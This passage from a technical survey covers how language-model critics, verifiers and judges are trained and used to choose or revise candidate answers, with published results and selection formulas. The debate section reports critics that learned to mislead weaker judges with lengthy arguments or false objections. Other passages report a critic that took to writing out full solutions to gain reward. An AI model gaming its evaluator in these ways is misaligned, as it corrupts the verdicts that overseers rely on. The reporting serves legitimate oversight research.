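Only 7.88% of the programs worked to begin with, and the supervised critic led the generator to break 38% of those. Reinforcement learning cut this to 11%. Nearly two thirds of its improvement over the supervised critic came from breaking fewer working programs, and the rest from repairing more broken ones. Reinforcement learning raised the share of working programs to 11.76%, which the prompted critic also reached when it could see the test results, so the training roughly made up for not having them.

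After five rounds of criticism and revision, 16.24% of the programs passed. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator it had not trained with. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate rose from 30.54% to 33.21% after one round. GPT-4o did better there with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder (35.36%) than with CTRL's (33.39%).

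Each CTRL critique ends with a verdict that determines whether revision stops. Xie and colleagues scored the verdicts by macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives correct and faulty programs equal weight. The score rose from 61.2% to 68.6% in the supervised stage, but only to 69.1% after reinforcement learning. The critic had become much more helpful, but only slightly better at distinguishing correct programs from faulty ones.

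### Why rewarding help alone damages judgment

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied this problem in mathematics. With $R(y) = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they tried three rewards based on the original answer $y$ and the revised answer $y'$:

$$r_{\text{refine}} = R(y'), \qquad r_{\Delta} = R(y') - R(y)$$

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ was wrong and } y' \text{ is right} \\ 0.2 & \text{if both are right} \\ 0 & \text{if } y' \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

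The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. The generator spoiled fewer correct answers but did not repair many more wrong ones. One likely reason is that advising the generator to change nothing is safe. The 3-billion-parameter generator already solved 66% of the GSM8K problems, so a critic could earn that much without reading the answers. Subtracting $R(y)$ does not remove this incentive, because $R(y)$ is the same for every critique of a given answer, so subtracting it does not change how those critiques rank.

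The third reward had the opposite effect. Because it gives five times as much for repairing a wrong answer as for preserving a right one, the critic recommended more changes, including to answers that were already correct. Each of the three rewards improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worsened them on the other.

Critique-RL trains the two skills in turn. The first stage uses the verdict reward from the previous section, $r_{\text{dis}}$, for judging the original answer. The second stage adds a reward for help but keeps the verdict reward at a lower weight:

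$$r = r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

It also penalizes the critic for drifting too far from the model that the first stage produced. Xi and colleagues compared the result with supervised training and with their own run of CTRL's method. These are the scores for 7-billion-parameter models:

| Critic | MATH answers correct after revision | MATH verdicts correct | GSM8K answers correct after revision | GSM8K verdicts correct |
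|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Supervised | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| CTRL's method | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

The advantage is smaller on other tests. On TheoremQA, which was outside the training data, Critique-RL reached 21.4%, compared with 21.1% for CTRL's method and 19.4% without a critic.

Training in two separate stages seems to matter less than rewarding both correct verdicts and useful criticism. When Xi and colleagues skipped the first stage but kept the combined reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's MATH score fell from 48.6% to 47.6%. When they instead removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage, the score fell to 47.3%, and the share of correct verdicts fell from 82.8% to 77.7%.

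Part of Critique-RL's gain came from better advice, not just better verdicts. It still beat the other methods when the system used an answer key to decide which answers needed revision, so that the critic only had to give useful advice. Xi and colleagues also compared revision with sampling more answers. One cycle of answer, critique and revision takes about three generations, so they matched each cycle with three fresh answers and took a majority vote in both cases. The revised answers did better.

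### Advice in the middle of a task

Some generators work in many steps, using tools such as a search engine and reading the results before deciding what to do next. Such a system is called an agent. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic named Caddie to advise an agent before it has finished. They let the agent work up to a randomly chosen step, sampled 16 critiques of its progress, and had the agent continue separately from each one. A critique's reward is the average success of its $N$ continuations:

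$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(\tau^{(i,n)})$$

Here $\tau^{(i,n)}$ is the full record of one attempt, and $R$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. $N$ was 1 in the main experiments. A variant of GRPO updated the critic while the agent stayed fixed. Unlike CTRL and Critique-RL, Caddie needed no supervised stage and no separate reward for verdicts.

On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, a 4-billion-parameter agent answered 21.6% of questions correctly by itself and 46.9% with Caddie. Caddie was trained from the same model as the agent. When that model was prompted to act as the critic without this training, the agent's score rose only to 23.3%. Prompting Kimi K3, a much stronger model, to act as the critic raised the score only to 29.1%. When Kimi K3 was the agent, Caddie raised its score from 38.6% to 51.0%, while both prompted critics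 lowered it. Caddie's gains were less consistent when agents had to search Wikipedia instead of a small set of supplied passages. The 4-billion-parameter agent improved by 10.8 percentage points, but three others improved by only 0.8 to 6.2.

Training the agent directly raised its score to 49.7%, slightly more than adding a critic did. Adding a critic to the improved agent raised the score further, to 63.6% with a new critic trained with that agent, but only to 51.7% with the critic trained with the original agent. A critic may therefore need retraining when the agent changes, because the agent's remaining weaknesses are different.

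Rewarding the outcome also gives the critic an incentive to do the task itself. Suppose a hint gives the agent a 60% chance of solving a mathematics problem, so the expected reward is 0.6. If the critic instead writes out a correct solution and the agent copies it, the reward is always 1, the maximum. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Polezhaev and colleagues saw the critic increasingly supply solutions after a few hundred training steps. They did not report this on MuSiQue, where the agent has to look up missing facts before either it or the critic can answer. But tool use does not fully prevent the problem. In two printed examples from another search task, Caddie gave the agent the exact paper title to answer with, although the agent had already found the title in both cases.

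A critic that writes solutions is a second generator, and it can only help with problems it can solve. CTRL's critic probably did more than supply solutions. Its base model solved 7.88% of the CodeContests problems and GPT-4o solved 20.61%, so passing on the critic's own solutions would probably have lowered GPT-4o's score unless training had made the critic a far better programmer.

### Faults that an outside checker can test

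A critic can also earn its reward by naming a fault that turns out to be real. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic reads an answer and proposes one specific way in which it is likely to fail, such as a doubtful fact in a biography or an input that might break a program. An outside checker tests that one point. If the fault is real, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed. With $R(s, a, c) = 1$ when answer $a$ to request $s$ passes the check $c$, the two models play the game

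$$\max_{\text{generator}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s, a, c)\right]$$

The critic cannot gain by inventing faults, and the checker does not have to examine the whole answer. Both models learn by DPO, although the method's name includes "reinforcement learning", and new outputs are sampled and checked in every round.

In one *RLAC* experiment, an 8-billion-parameter generator wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the checker compared the disputed facts with Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 0.653 to 0.889. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 and needed 5.7 times as many checks. On coding tasks, *RLAC* ran 192,000 tests and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score across nine benchmark results from 50.8 to 53.2. Training on full test suites ran 7.86 million tests and reached 52.3.

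The checker has to be reliable. In a biography experiment with a smaller generator, replacing the checker's results with random labels brought the score slightly below the untrained model's. The critic also has to keep learning. In the code experiment, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds when the critic was fixed, but stayed above 39% when the critic was still being trained. These experiments measure the trained generator, so they do not show how well the critic would choose among finished answers.

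### Critiques read by a weaker judge

When no program can check whether a criticism is right, a judge has to decide. In one form of a method called debate, a generator proposes an answer, a critic of similar ability comments on it, and a weaker judge reads both and gives the verdict. The hope is that the judge can check a specific objection more easily than the whole answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with prompted critics and prompted judges. The tasks were competition programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from colored grids. The same model served as generator and critic, and the critic was free to agree with the answer. For comparison, the generator also defended its answer to the judge with no critic present. The last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking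 when it reached a correct verdict, first without the critic and then with it. Its figures come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the experiments by the same researchers.

| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
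| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted (its false acceptance rate) fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed. The gain depends partly on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt halved the first pairing's gain to 7.3 points.

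One of the programming problems was to construct a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposed program rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and suggested testing $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, which is impossible because the sum must be at least 5. The judge worked through the case and changed its verdict.

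In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for $n = 0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, rejected the objection because it wrongly believed that the program handled zero separately. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checks the objections. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so five pairings are too few to show which matters more. Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after reading only the critic's first message as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

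Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used debate to choose among candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, and a weaker model estimated the chance that an answer was correct after reading it with a critique. If $J(a, c)$ is that estimate for answer $a$ and critique $c$, the ideal choice is the answer that holds up best against its most damaging critique:

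$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_c J(a, c)$$

None of the models had special training for this. On LiveCodeBench, when the judge's score alone decided the choice, the chosen program was less likely to be correct the more candidates there were. Adding a critique removed this effect. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference on LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles or Lean proofs. A rebuttal from the generator improved the choice on code and puzzles but made it worse on Lean. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment regards the value of stronger critics as unresolved.

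In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single Gemini model as both generator and critic on competition mathematics. A weaker Gemini model served as a fixed, prompted judge and voted eight times on each answer. The generator's reward was the share $r$ of votes that accepted the answer, and the critic's was $1 - r$. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained against the judge without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the known answers.

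This design rewards the critic for persuading the judge, even when the answer is correct. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a word limit, set at 150 or lower, but the limit also left less room for legitimate explanations. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the generator became more accurate but the critic still learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues also used the known answers to train a critic to persuade the judge. This critic learned slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent and hard to change.

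## Choosing among candidates, and how critic errors limit the gain

However a critic learned to judge, a system still has to turn its judgments into a choice. A useful critic has to beat a random pick. The most it can achieve is coverage, the chance that at least one of the N candidates is correct, because selection cannot find a correct answer that the generator never wrote. The share of the possible gain shows how far a critic gets from one to the other:

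$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the critic} - \text{accuracy of a random pick}}{\text{coverage} - \text{accuracy of a random pick}}$$

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) ran an experiment in which the judge's error rate was known exactly. A one-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. The judge was a program, rather than a language model, that compared each final answer with the known one. Hou then made the judge less accurate, either by reversing a randomly chosen fraction of its verdicts or by having it check only the answer's format.

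| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 20.9% | 0% |
| Most common answer, no judge | 45.5% | 44% |
| Judge with no errors | 77.2% | 100% |
| Judge with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% |
| Judge with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% |
| Judge with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% | 0% |
| Judge that checks only the format | 21.3% | 1% |

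For the judge with 10% of its verdicts reversed, the share is $(0.531 - 0.209)/(0.772 - 0.209) \approx 0.57$, so being wrong one time in ten loses over 40% of the possible gain. A judge that is right seven times in ten does worse than a majority vote, which picks the most common answer and needs no judge.

The same errors did much less harm in training. When Hou used the verdicts with 10% reversed as rewards for GRPO, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that exact verdicts gave. These errors largely cancel over thousands of verdicts, as random errors in a critic's training labels do, but selection depends on the few verdicts about one question's candidates.

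### Procedures and their costs

The table lists the main ways to choose among candidates and how many critic calls each requires. In each call, the critic reads either a single candidate or a pair.

| Procedure | What the system keeps | Critic calls | With 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | The candidate with the top score | $N$ | 16 |
| Random accepted candidate | Any candidate the critic accepts | At most $N$ | Up to 16 |
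| Weighted vote | The final answer with the largest total score | $N$ | 16 |
| Knockout tournament | The candidate that wins every round | $N-1$, or double in both orders | 15 or 30 |
| Swiss-style tournament | The candidate with the best record | $N$ to $3N$ | 16 to 48 |
| Averaging $V$ judgments | The candidate with the best average | $NV$ | 128 if $V=8$ |
| Stepwise search | The best next step, at each step | $N$ × number of steps | 480 for 30 steps |
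| Comparison and revision | The best candidate after several rewrites | $TNK/2 + NM/2$ | 176 if $T=3$, $K=4$, $M=10$ |

Picking at random among accepted candidates suits a critic that only answers yes or no. The first accepted candidate is as likely to be correct as any other, so the system can stop there, which can take less computation than scoring every candidate.

A weighted vote adds up the critic's scores for all candidates that reach the same final answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. It needs answers that software can match, such as numbers, so it does not work for essays or most code. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested weighted voting on 500 MATH problems with a small purpose-built verifier. With two candidates per problem, a plain vote cannot settle a disagreement, and it reached 70.0% accuracy. The weighted vote reached 72.7%.

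Both kinds of voting depend on how often the generator is right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separates questions where most sampled answers are correct from those where most are wrong. When most were correct, a plain vote was almost perfect and a learned verifier added nothing. When most are wrong, a vote can do no better than a random pick. A critic is therefore mainly useful when the correct answer is in the minority.

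#### Tournaments

A knockout tournament needs few comparisons, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) guards against this by having several verifiers vote on each match, with each verifier reading the pair in both orders. Ties are broken at random. With three verifiers and sixteen candidates, this takes $15 \times 3 \times 2 = 90$ calls.

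Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, use a Swiss-style tournament, in which no candidate drops out. The critic reads two candidates and scores both from 1 to 10. Every candidate first gets a minimum number of matches. The remaining matches go to pairs with similar records, where the order is most uncertain. A candidate's record is its share of wins, weighted by how decisive each match was:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right)$$

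Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores, and $\tau$ is a small minimum weight. A candidate that wins one match 9 to 2 and loses another 6 to 7 has a record of $0.78/(0.78 + 0.11) \approx 0.88$, because the narrow loss gets little weight.

Singh and colleagues found that scoring candidates separately often fails to distinguish them. On one programming problem, a prompted judge gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score, although only four were correct. The program it chose was too slow to pass the tests, while the tournament found a correct one. A prompted 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 45% on code benchmarks with the tournament and 33% with separate scores, using 64 model calls in all, including those that wrote the programs.

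In one experiment, a single model was trained by reinforcement learning as both generator and critic. The critic earned a reward only for scores close to the true ones, because otherwise it learned to give every program a middling score. On LiveCodeBench, the version trained to compare pairs of programs reached 53.9%, and one trained to score programs separately reached 47.4%. The two versions differ as generators as well as critics, so the gap doesn't come from selection alone.

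#### Choosing at each step

A system can also choose among candidates during a task. At each step in *Mid-Harness* (2026), a command-line agent samples several possible next actions, a verifier picks one, and the agent carries it out. The verifier, either prompted or distilled from another model, can score each action separately, compare pairs, or read the whole list in a single call. Reading the whole list takes the fewest calls. A 30-step task needs 30, compared with 480 if the verifier separately scores sixteen actions per step.

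Choosing at each step can stop a mistake before the agent builds on it, but the verifier has to judge an action before seeing its consequences. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If any bad action would ruin the task and the verifier picks a good one 98% of the time at each step, a 30-step task succeeds only about 55% of the time ($0.98^{30}$).

#### Comparing and then revising

The critiques written during a comparison can also guide a revision. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 20 programs for each problem and to compare each program with four others. A Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as the reward models in the first section, turned the results into a ranking. The system discarded the bottom quarter, rewrote the rest using the critiques, and also kept the top quarter unchanged. After three rounds, it compared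 each program with ten others and submitted the winner. The total was about 285 calls:

$$\underbrace{20}_{\text{write}} + 3\,\Big(\underbrace{40}_{\text{compare}} + \underbrace{15}_{\text{revise}}\Big) + \underbrace{100}_{\text{final comparison}} = 285$$

On the 64 hardest problems, a single program passed 11% of the time. Choosing from the original 20 programs raised this to 23%. Perfect selection would have reached 50%, the coverage of those programs, so choosing achieved about 31% of the possible gain. After three rounds of revision, the chosen program also passed 50% of the time. Revision can exceed the original coverage because it creates new candidates.

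In a separate test of one revision round, revising with the critiques fixed 24.2% of wrong programs and broke 3.1% of correct ones. Revising without a critique fixed 15.7% and broke 2.1%. Much of the benefit therefore came from having another attempt.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the quality of the selection to pairwise comparison. On 500 test pairs of programs, comparing the two was 86% accurate, while scoring them separately was 59% accurate. When the judge chose from the original programs for the hardest problems, comparison took far fewer calls but was not more accurate. Four comparisons per program (40 calls in all) reached 23%, while fourteen separate judgments per program (280 calls in all) reached 26%.

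### The success formula

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for a critic that accepts or rejects each candidate, followed by a random pick among those it accepts. It requires three numbers:

- $p$, the solve rate, is the chance that a candidate is correct.
- $t$, the true acceptance rate, is the chance that the critic accepts a correct candidate.
- $f$, the false acceptance rate, is the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

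A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $a = tp$. It is wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$, so the total chance of acceptance is

$$s = a + f(1-p)$$

The critic rejects all N candidates with probability $(1-s)^N$, assuming that the candidates are independent attempts at the same problem. Otherwise the system picks an accepted candidate, and the chance that an accepted candidate is correct is $a/s$. Multiplying the chance of having something to pick by the chance that the pick is correct gives

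$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

As N grows, the term in brackets approaches 1 and success rises toward a ceiling of $a/s$. Suppose the generator solves a problem 30% of the time and the critic accepts 90% of correct candidates, so $a = 0.27$. With $f = 0.1$, $s$ is 0.34 and the ceiling is 79%. With $f = 0.4$, $s$ is 0.55 and the ceiling is 49%.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success if $f = 0.1$ | Success if $f = 0.4$ |
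|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 64.3% | 47.1% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 64 | ~100% | 79.4% | 49.1% |

With only one candidate, filtering with the critic lowers the share of problems solved, because the critic sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other to send. Iyengar found this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, sending only the patches that a language-model verifier accepted lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

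The ceiling is easier to interpret as odds. If $C$ is the ceiling,

$$\frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

The critic multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $t/f$, which is 9 in the better case above. A stricter critic with $t = 0.45$ and $f = 0.05$ has the same ratio and the same ceiling, but needs more candidates to reach it. The ceiling is also much lower on harder problems. With the better critic, it falls from 79% to about 16% when the generator solves the problem only 2% of the time.

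Real test sets mix easy and hard problems, which lowers the average accuracy. If every GSM8K question in Hou's experiment had the average solve rate of 20.9%, the formula would give a ceiling of 70% with 10% of verdicts reversed, and 38% with 30% reversed. The actual results were 53.1% and 28.7%. On 23% of the questions, none of the 32 answers was correct, so no judge could have chosen a correct one.

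Coverage is also lower when problems vary in difficulty. In data that Iyengar analyzed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

#### When more candidates do harm

The formula treats sending a wrong answer and sending nothing as equally bad. If a wrong answer is worse, extra candidates can reduce the value of the system. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this case for imperfect verifiers. With error rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the best number of candidates was three or fewer, even ignoring the compute needed to generate them.

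For example, suppose half the tasks are easy ($p = 0.9$) and half are impossible ($p = 0$), and the critic has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and sending nothing scores zero. The average score is 0.35 with one candidate, 0.38 with two and 0.35 with three. After two candidates, almost every easy task has an accepted answer, so further candidates mostly give the critic more chances to accept a wrong answer on the impossible tasks.

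### What changes with the highest score

The ceiling $a/s$ is the precision of the critic's acceptances: the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Keeping the highest score instead makes the result depend on precision at the very top of the scale. Let $H(y)$ be the chance that a random candidate scores below $y$. A correct candidate with score $Y$ wins if the other $N-1$ candidates all score lower, which happens with probability $H(Y)^{N-1}$. If ties are impossible, the chance of choosing a correct candidate is therefore

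$$P_N = Np\;\mathbb{E}\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right]$$

where the average is over the scores of correct candidates. With enough candidates, the winner almost always comes from the top of the score range, and success approaches the share of correct candidates there.

That share may be higher or lower than $a/s$. Suppose the earlier critic with a ceiling of 79% also scores candidates from 1 to 10. If 20% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones get a 10, about 90% of the candidates with a 10 are correct. If 8% of wrong candidates get a 10 instead, and the share of correct ones stays at 20%, only about 52% are correct. The limit therefore depends on how often the critic gives its highest scores to wrong candidates, compared with correct ones. Cobbe and colleagues blamed such mistakes when their gains shrank with very large numbers of candidates.

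The better way to choose a candidate can differ between benchmarks. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used a method called Weaver to combine the outputs of 33 reward models and prompted judges into a single score. Iyengar used their published data to compare keeping the candidate with the highest Weaver score with picking one that prompted judges accepted. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring candidate was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, and the accepted candidate about 81%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest-scoring candidate was correct about 43% of the time, while choosing with a single judge call per candidate was correct 46% to 49% of the time.

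### Judges that make the same mistakes

Taking the majority of several judgments should reduce random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that most judges share. Iyengar looked at eight prompted judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges.

Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own chance $q$ of being accepted by a randomly chosen judge. As the number of judges grows, the majority accepts every candidate with $q$ above one half and rejects those below it. Suppose $q$ is 75% for 60% of wrong answers and 5% for the rest. One judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, but a large majority vote accepts 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, and the generator is right 40% of the time, replacing one judge with a large majority vote lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

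Precision doesn't always fall when false acceptances rise, because true acceptances may rise too. If $T_k$ and $F_k$ are the true and false acceptance rates for a majority of $k$ judges, moving from one judge to $k$ lowers the ceiling exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised false acceptances from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and true acceptances from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The condition held, but success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, so the eight extra calls did little good or harm. On GPQA, nine calls reduced false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 with 64.

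#### Counting independent votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, averaging their votes reduces noise about as much as averaging this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli prompted nine models from seven developers to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to no more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes.

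All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two related datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were correlated, even when these methods could use the correct labels.

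Panels of judges can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping products. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it was more accurate than any single configuration. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

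#### Looking for specific errors

Changing the judge's task may help more than repeating it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared two ways to judge solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. The first samples up to 64 verdicts on a solution and counts the votes. The second searches for specific errors and checks whether each one is real. With about 128,000 tokens per solution and settings that rejected at most 5% of correct solutions, voting caught 41.4% of wrong solutions and the error search caught 86.2%. A version of the error search with a model trained to check the proposed errors caught 94.8%.

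These differences greatly affect selection. If 30% of the candidate solutions were correct and each method accepted 95% of the correct ones, the ceilings would be about 41%, 75% and 89%.

### Weighting weak judges by their accuracy

Weaver combines the judgments of 33 models more selectively than a simple vote would. None were made for the test tasks. Some are reward models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and others are models prompted to act as judges. Their accuracy varies widely, so a plain average gives poor judges too much influence. The right weight for each judge could be learned from enough labeled answers, but when Saad-Falcon and colleagues used labels for only 1% of the answers, accuracy fell by about 20%.

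Weaver instead estimates accuracy from how often judges agree. It converts each score into a yes or no and removes the least useful judges. If two judges $i$ and $j$ make independent errors, the chance that both accept an answer is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = t_i t_j\, p + f_i f_j\,(1-p)$$

The left side can be counted without labels, and a few labeled questions are enough to estimate $p$. With many pairs of judges, there are enough such equations to estimate every judge's $t$ and $f$. Weaver then combines the votes by Bayes' rule. An acceptance from judge $i$ multiplies the answer's odds of being correct by $t_i/f_i$, and a rejection multiplies them by $(1-t_i)/(1-f_i)$.

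Shared mistakes break the assumption of independence. Two judges that accept the same wrong answers agree often, which can lead the method to overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding judges, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

They tested Weaver on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, averaging over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions:

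| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 0% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 16% |
| Single leading reward model | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% | 100% |

These results may be too optimistic for ordinary use. One refinement of Weaver groups questions by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers, which nobody would know for new questions. That may partly explain why Weaver reached 72.1% on GPQA's Diamond subset in this test but only about 43% in Iyengar's, which covered 646 GPQA questions.

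Running 33 judges on 100 answers also takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore used training without reinforcement learning to make a 400-million-parameter model imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and, by their figures, used 1.01 exaFLOPs per question instead of 35.35. They trained and tested it on different questions from the same benchmark, so it may not work as well on other tasks.

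### Dividing a budget between answers and checks

Every critic call uses computation that could have produced another candidate. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses at equal cost. If the system writes $S$ solutions and judges each one $V$ times, and a judgment is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

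$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

With $\lambda = 2$, generating 16 solutions and judging each one eight times takes $16 \times 17 = 272$ times as much compute as generating one solution, which is enough for a majority vote over 272 solutions.

On MATH, Singhi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to write solutions and a copy trained by supervised learning to judge them. The judge needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and the judge beat it by 3.8%, but with 128 times the computation. With QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason but only prompted to judge, judging needed four times the computation to match voting and 16 times to beat it by 2.5%.

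The judge helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% over voting. The judge trained with supervision reached the same accuracy as a prompted one with up to 16 times less computation. These comparisons do not apply to tasks where voting is impossible, such as writing an essay.

For larger budgets, Singhi and colleagues estimated how to divide the computation:

$$S \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V \propto C^{0.39}$$

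With ten times the budget, this rule calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many judgments of each.

Iyengar tested an adaptation of this rule against simpler ones, using prompted judges and counting each judge call the same as one candidate toward the budget. Another method, SPLIT, first collects 32 answers to each of a set of questions with known solutions. It uses these to estimate the solve rate and the judges' error rates, then applies the success formula to choose how many candidates to generate and how many judge calls to make. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost compared with the best division of the budget in hindsight.

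| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The best division depends on the judges' errors. Extra judge calls did not help on MATH-500, where judges shared many mistakes, but were worthwhile on GPQA. In other tests, the adapted rule lost about 12 points on MATH because it chose a generator that exceeded the smallest budgets, so it submitted no answers at those budgets. The original rule was meant for a single generator, so this failure comes from the adaptation. To gain its advantage, SPLIT needs labeled questions that resemble the ones the system will face.

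### Selecting an answer or solving the problem afresh

A critic may appear to select well because it solves the problem itself and then picks the candidate that matches its answer. In that case, the candidates may add little, and using the critic as the generator could take less compute. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this by running the same judge with and without the candidates. The difference in accuracy shows how much the candidates helped.

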